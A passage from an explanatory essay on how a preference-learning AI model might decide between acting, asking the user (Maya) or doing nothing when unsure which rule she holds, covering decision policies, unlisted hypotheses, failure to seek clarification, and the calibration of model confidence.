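When the age rule's probability is 0.70, a learner that maximizes expected value asks Maya. After she says that parents may read a sixteen-year-old's chats, the probability rises to 0.98, and the learner sends the summary without asking. A learner that avoids the worst case does nothing both times, because doing nothing has a value of 0 and the other options could lose 0.5 or 10. A learner that defers to Maya whenever it is less than 99% sure asks her both times.

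Philosophers have debated similar policies for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) explains one influential approach, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set out in 2020. It weighs each view by its credibility and by the moral value each action has under that view. Maya's assistant is trying to learn which view she holds, not which one is correct, but the calculation is the same. It also requires the values under different hypotheses to be on a common scale, which is difficult in both cases. If an unwanted summary counts as a loss of 10, the learner should send it once the age rule's probability exceeds 0.95. If the loss is 100, the threshold rises to 0.995. The learner therefore has to estimate how strongly Maya would object as well as whether she would.

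Avoiding the worst case doesn't require probabilities, but it can give too much weight to remote possibilities. If the chats might mention a plan to run away, doing nothing could have the worst outcome. Once a learner considers enough possibilities, every action could end in disaster. A fixed threshold for deferring ignores the stakes, so the assistant would interrupt Maya as readily about a song as about a child's private messages.

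Sometimes the learner should combine the hypotheses instead of choosing between them. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that an old concept sometimes has one clear extrapolation, sometimes several, and sometimes a mix. For example, Maya may object both to people seeing private words and to people learning their content. One option is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the two candidate rewards, which penalizes neglecting either one. Rewards of 5 and 5 then score higher (about 3.2) than rewards of 9 and 1 (about 2.2), although both pairs add up to 10.

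### A hypothesis that nobody listed

All of these methods can fail if the right generalization is missing from the learner's list. Suppose Maya accepts parents reading a sixteen-year-old's chats but objects to any machine reading private messages. Her answer about parents raises the age rule's probability to 0.98, and a learner that maximizes expected value sends the summary. Its calculation is correct, but neither rule takes machines into account. Two heads whose predictions don't depend on who does the reading would both classify the summary as acceptable, so DivDis would not select the case for her to label.

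To avoid this error, the learner has to recognize that Maya might object to machine readers, but a rough estimate of that chance could be enough. If it had given this possibility a separate 10% chance, the probability that she accepts the summary would be about 0.88. Sending the summary would then have an expected value of −0.32, compared with +0.38 for asking.

A language model could add hypotheses to the list, but Choudhury and colleagues found that models were typically far too confident in a few of them. Even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted answers it had already received, and this got worse as the conversation went on. The researchers had the model generate varied batches of hypotheses, discarded those that conflicted with earlier answers, and gave the rest equal weight. Choosing questions by their expected information gain over these hypotheses raised the success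 rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model. The list still lacks any possibility that the model never generates.

### Do models recognize ambiguity?

Models can often recognize an ambiguous question but still fail to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time.

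Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the models even less likely to ask. If personal messages have the same effect, an assistant with years of Maya's messages might ask her fewer questions even when none of them address the new case. The models in this study, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may ask more often. The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it suggests a simple remedy of having the model check for ambiguity as a separate step before it answers.

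Standard measures of uncertainty may not detect that several generalizations fit. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that measured uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model answered incorrectly. The model picks one reading and appears confident in it, as it does when a value profile mentions only one of Maya's possible rules.

### Can a learner trust its confidence?

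The calculations above also assume that the learner is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two models scored better than the human tester on a measure that rewards accurate confidence, but several others did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly.

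Confidence seems less reliable when models act as agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, perhaps because an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. Their confidence was still useful for ranking cases. An assistant could therefore ask Maya about the decisions it is least confident in, but it should not use a stated confidence of 95% in an expected-value calculation without adjusting it first.

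Evidence also suggests that models are overconfident about values. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. A measure of indecision was 0.6 for people but at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, which were overconfident even where their preferences differed from people's. In tests on Llama 3.1 models from 2024, Canavan and colleagues found that many of the methods they tried were at least as confident about contested political claims as about solutions to maths problems. One method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

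Training on individuals' ratings can produce much better probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues report that the models they trained to predict ratings from value profiles were well calibrated on held-out data. This is good evidence that models can avoid overconfidence about people's opinions. But this result, like their others, doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of cases.

Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration on new cases. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions about Maya with 90% confidence, and 90 are correct. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it could have been right in 88 of 95 familiar cases and only 2 of the 5 where she had never expressed a view.

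Until models recognize unfamiliar cases more reliably, designers could require an assistant to ask before acting in certain situations, however confident it is. For example, it could ask Maya before it first uses any new ability on private messages. This rule would have made the assistant ask before summarizing the sixteen-year-old's chats, but it only covers the kinds of new situations that the designers foresaw.
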